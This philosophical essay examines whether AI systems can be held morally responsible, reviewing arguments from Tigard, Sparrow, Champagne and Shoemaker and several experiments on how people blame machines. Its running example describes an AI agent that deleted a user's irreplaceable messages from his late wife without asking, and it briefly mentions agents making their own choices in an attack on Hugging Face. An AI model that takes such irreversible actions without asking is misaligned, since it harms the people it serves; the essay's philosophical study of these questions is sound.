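Some philosophers see responsibility as a property that an agent has or lacks, whatever anyone thinks. Others see it as a process, following a reading of Strawson that gives priority to the practice of holding people responsible. Tigard does not fully side with either view, but he thinks the process matters enough to leave room for machines. Even if a machine lacks the right sort of inner life, people can restrict or correct it when it causes harm and reward it when it behaves well. A system that learns could learn from such treatment what its community expects, much as a child learns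 from blame. He grants that this is less than the responsibility people ascribe to one another, and that sanctions are less likely to work on a system more intelligent than people.

Arthur could therefore take away the agent's permission to delete files, and the developer could use his complaint to train it to check first. Both steps would be sensible, but it is less clear that either would amount to holding the agent accountable.

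### Can anyone punish a machine that cannot suffer?

Robert Sparrow argues that blaming an autonomous weapon would be pointless because the target of a punishment "must be capable of suffering". Tigard replies that a court that imprisons a psychopath has punished him, even if he does not suffer as a normal person would. Similarly, Tigard says, an AI system might suffer the consequences of what it did without feeling anything. Marc Champagne objects that this uses "suffer" in two senses, since a bridge can suffer the consequences of a flood without anyone feeling sorry for it.

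The psychopath is a weaker example than he seems, since someone who feels no remorse in prison may still hate being there, as Colin would because he would miss his cruises. If a prisoner minded nothing that prison did to him, we would naturally say that the court had tried and failed to punish him. Companies are a better example for Tigard, who notes that people punish them with fines although a company can hardly respond as a wrongdoer should. A fine takes away money the company needs for its own purposes, and its managers usually mind. An AI system could be punished in this limited way if it had aims of its own that the punishment would set back. As far as anyone can tell, Arthur's agent loses nothing it wants when he takes away its permission to delete files.

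The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* responds to Sparrow's objection by describing a kind of guilt a machine could have. A military robot has to tell soldiers from civilians and will sometimes get this wrong. It will therefore need an internal state, which the article calls "machine guilt", that prompts it to revise its picture of the world so that it does not repeat the mistake. But a spam filter also revises itself when a user reports a misfiled message, and the user is not punishing it. Human guilt concerns the person one has wronged. A robot that shot a civilian, and then corrected itself exactly as it would after shooting a tree, would have learned from its error without recognising that it had wronged anyone.

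*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow 2021) suggests why an apology from the machine would not be enough either. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, it argues that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. If Arthur's sister tells him that she knows what the messages meant, her words carry weight because she knew his wife and has lost people herself. The agent can say the same words, but it has not lived through anything that would give them that weight.

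### Champagne's tourist

Champagne, in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, thinks that Tigard makes too much of the process of holding someone responsible. People normally hold someone responsible because they think he really is, and stop when they find out that he is not. Champagne recalls a woman in Quebec who cared for hospital patients for 20 years before officials discovered that she was not a nurse. There was no evidence that she had done the work badly, but it still mattered to people that she had not been a real nurse.

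Champagne's main argument concerns a tourist in China whom officials arrest as a spy. They demand to know where he has hidden a secret briefcase. He truthfully says he doesn't know, which is also what a spy would say. State television broadcasts the story, and more than a billion people blame him. Being blamed does not make him guilty or give him knowledge of where the briefcase is. Champagne thinks a robot is in the same position because it lacks the mental states that would make it blameworthy, even if everyone blames it and its replies sound exactly like a guilty person's.

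The example is a good objection to the view that blame alone makes its target responsible, but it does not show that blaming a robot is a mistake. The tourist is innocent because he did not spy, whereas a robot may have done the harm. We can compare the robot to the tourist only if we already agree that it lacks the mental states in question, which is what Véliz and Semler dispute.

Tigard replies that he presented the two views as extremes only to distinguish them clearly, and that most theorists probably hold something in between. He points out that even Champagne writes that a man whom a jury has found guilty "is (and thus was) guilty", as if the verdict made him so. Champagne also thinks that people have believed in real responsibility for too long to give it up, but Tigard answers that Strawson's enormous influence shows otherwise. Strawson has mainly influenced philosophers, though,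 so this is poor evidence about everyone else.

Tigard concedes that AI systems are too different in kind from us to be candidates for the same sort of responsibility as other people. He maintains that responsibility is found mainly in human communities, which now contain artificial agents and have to decide how to treat them. Champagne could accept much of this.

Shoemaker's theory is a third option. It ties blameworthiness to human emotions but allows that anger can be mistaken. On this view, the billion viewers' anger at the tourist is mistaken because he showed nobody ill will.

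Champagne also appeals to *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which spent a whole episode on whether the android Data deserved praise and blame, while nobody had such doubts about the alien Worf. He takes this as a sign of a strong, perhaps unchangeable, intuition that favours beings made of flesh. But if being blamed by a billion people does not make the tourist guilty, then a widely shared intuition does not exempt a robot from blame.

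### Is correction without desert still accountability?

Gogoshin observes in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* that, regardless of whether machines can be responsible, we still have to ask what good blame and praise do. One plausible answer is that they improve people's behaviour. If this were accountability's only purpose, a machine that behaved better after correction would be accountable in the way that matters, whether or not it deserved blame or praise.

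But people also care whether blame is deserved. If a court jails an innocent man, it does him an injustice, and he can fittingly resent it. Suppose Arthur takes away his agent's permissions and then learns that a fault in the phone had wiped the messages. He has inconvenienced himself for nothing, and he may owe the developer an apology, but he has not been unfair to the agent unless it had something to lose. Restricting, correcting and rewarding machines therefore belongs mainly to Strawson's objective attitude. Tigard's proposal describes a useful practice, but calling it accountability exaggerates its resemblance to what people demand of one another.

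Instead of asking the developer to retrain the agent, Arthur could tell it what the messages meant to him. Suppose that, without further instructions, it then asks him before deleting a photograph of his wife's handwriting, even though asking slows down its task. This would be some evidence for the cognitive part of regard, because the agent would have changed its behaviour in response to something it had learned about his point of view. If that part is enough, the agent might be accountable to Arthur to a small degree.

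Arthur does have other people to be angry with. Somebody at the company decided to let the agent delete files without asking, and that person can imagine losing such messages.

### Whom do people blame?

If responsibility is partly a practice, it matters whether people hold machines responsible. In a 2012 experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues, 40 students each played a game in which they could win $20 by reaching a target set by the researchers. Robovie, a humanoid robot, then wrongly told them that they had missed it. In interviews afterwards, 65 percent of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. They thought it less accountable than a person would have been, but more accountable than a vending machine. The students had just missed out on a real prize because of the robot, so their reactions are better evidence than answers to an imaginary story would be. However,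 people who blame a robot may not think that it could appreciate what it had done to them.

In an older survey, published in 2007 by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, more than 2,000 people compared pairs of characters, including a baby, a five-year-old girl, a dog, a chimpanzee and a robot called Kismet. Their judgments fell along two dimensions, experience (such as the capacity for fear and pain) and agency (such as the capacity for planning and self-control). They thought the baby had a lot of experience and little agency, and the robot had some agency and hardly any experience. How much they thought a character would deserve punishment for causing a death depended strongly on its agency and only weakly on its experience.

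On this evidence, ordinary opinion is closer to Semler's view than to Sparrow's, because people did not treat the capacity to suffer as the main condition for deserving punishment. But the respondents had to choose which of two characters deserved punishment more, so some may have thought that neither did. People might also judge a fluent chatbot differently from Kismet, a mechanical head that could do little more than make faces and babble.

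In 2021, Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha reported two experiments, each with 200 participants, in which either a person or an AI program decided whether to release defendants on bail or gave advice about the decision. They asked participants about eight notions of responsibility, based partly on Shoemaker's three senses. Participants blamed the program about as much as a person in the same role and considered it equally responsible as a cause. They ascribed more responsibility to the person when the question concerned the present or the future, such as who was in charge of the task. They expected both to justify their decisions.

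Participants' demand for a justification is a better sign of what they wanted than their ratings of blame, and it concerns answerability. As with the survey about JoJo, the dictator's son, a rating of blame does not show whether the person who gave it was angry, so the ratings do not establish that people find AI systems as accountable as human beings.

People's beliefs about a machine's mind seem to influence how much they blame it. Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, told 347 participants about an AI system that used a new fertiliser and so risked poisoning people, varying the system's abilities between participants. The more sophisticated the system, the more willing participants were to say that it knew of the risk, and those who said so tended to blame it more and its human user less. So people, like Strawson, seem to consider what an agent knew when they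 blame it. They may still be wrong about what a particular system knows, especially if its makers advertise it as a thinking partner.

In another experiment from the same year, Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer had 513 participants judge a human, a company or a robot that knowingly risked causing serious harm. Participants rated all three similarly for wrongness and blame. Given the option of saying that the robot "knew" only in a metaphorical sense, they mostly declined. But they blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it did not, whereas people are usually angrier at a reckless driver who hits a dog than at one who doesn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that participants may have sensed that blaming the robot would excuse the humans responsible. If so, participants' answers reflected the effects of blaming the robot as well as what they thought it deserved.

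Researchers have also measured outrage, which is closer to the anger that Shoemaker associates with accountability. In 2022 Yochanan Bigman and colleagues reported eight studies about companies that had discriminated against women in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, mainly because they thought the algorithm was less likely to be prejudiced. Strawson's account would predict this, since it treats outrage as a response to ill will. People were also less inclined to hold the company responsible when an algorithm discriminated, although a company that chooses a discriminatory algorithm has made a decision that it can answer for.

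In two studies published in 2021, with 3,559 participants in total, Lima and colleagues found that people wanted to punish AI systems and robots for causing harm, though they did not think the machines had mental states. They also did not expect punishment to deter the machines or give them what they deserved. The desire to punish may be like kicking a door that has trapped one's finger, or it may be a way of condemning what happened. Either motive would explain why participants wanted a punishment they thought would not work, but acting on it would not make the machine accountable.

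Blaming an AI system can hurt its victims if it draws attention away from the people involved. Minjoo Joo found in 2024 that people who attributed a more human-like mind to an AI system blamed it more for its wrongs, and that the company behind it then received less blame. Meier, Wylie and Laham note in *Who's to Blame?* that earlier studies mostly involved a single agent or a machine under human supervision, so little is known about how people divide blame when a human and a machine each contribute to the harm independently. They examined such cases in three studies with 628 participants. These cases are common. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's staff missed warnings and the agents made their own choices.

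A more useful study for understanding marginal agency would repeat the same story of harm with a six-year-old, a dog, a callous adult and an AI system in turn as the culprit. It would ask people separately about their disdain, disapproval and anger, and then what would make the anger go away. If people said that a software update would satisfy them as well as an apology, their anger at the AI system would be like anger at a phone that has stopped working. If they still wanted it to understand what it had done, they would be treating it as accountable, though they might be mistaken, like the billion people who blamed the tourist.
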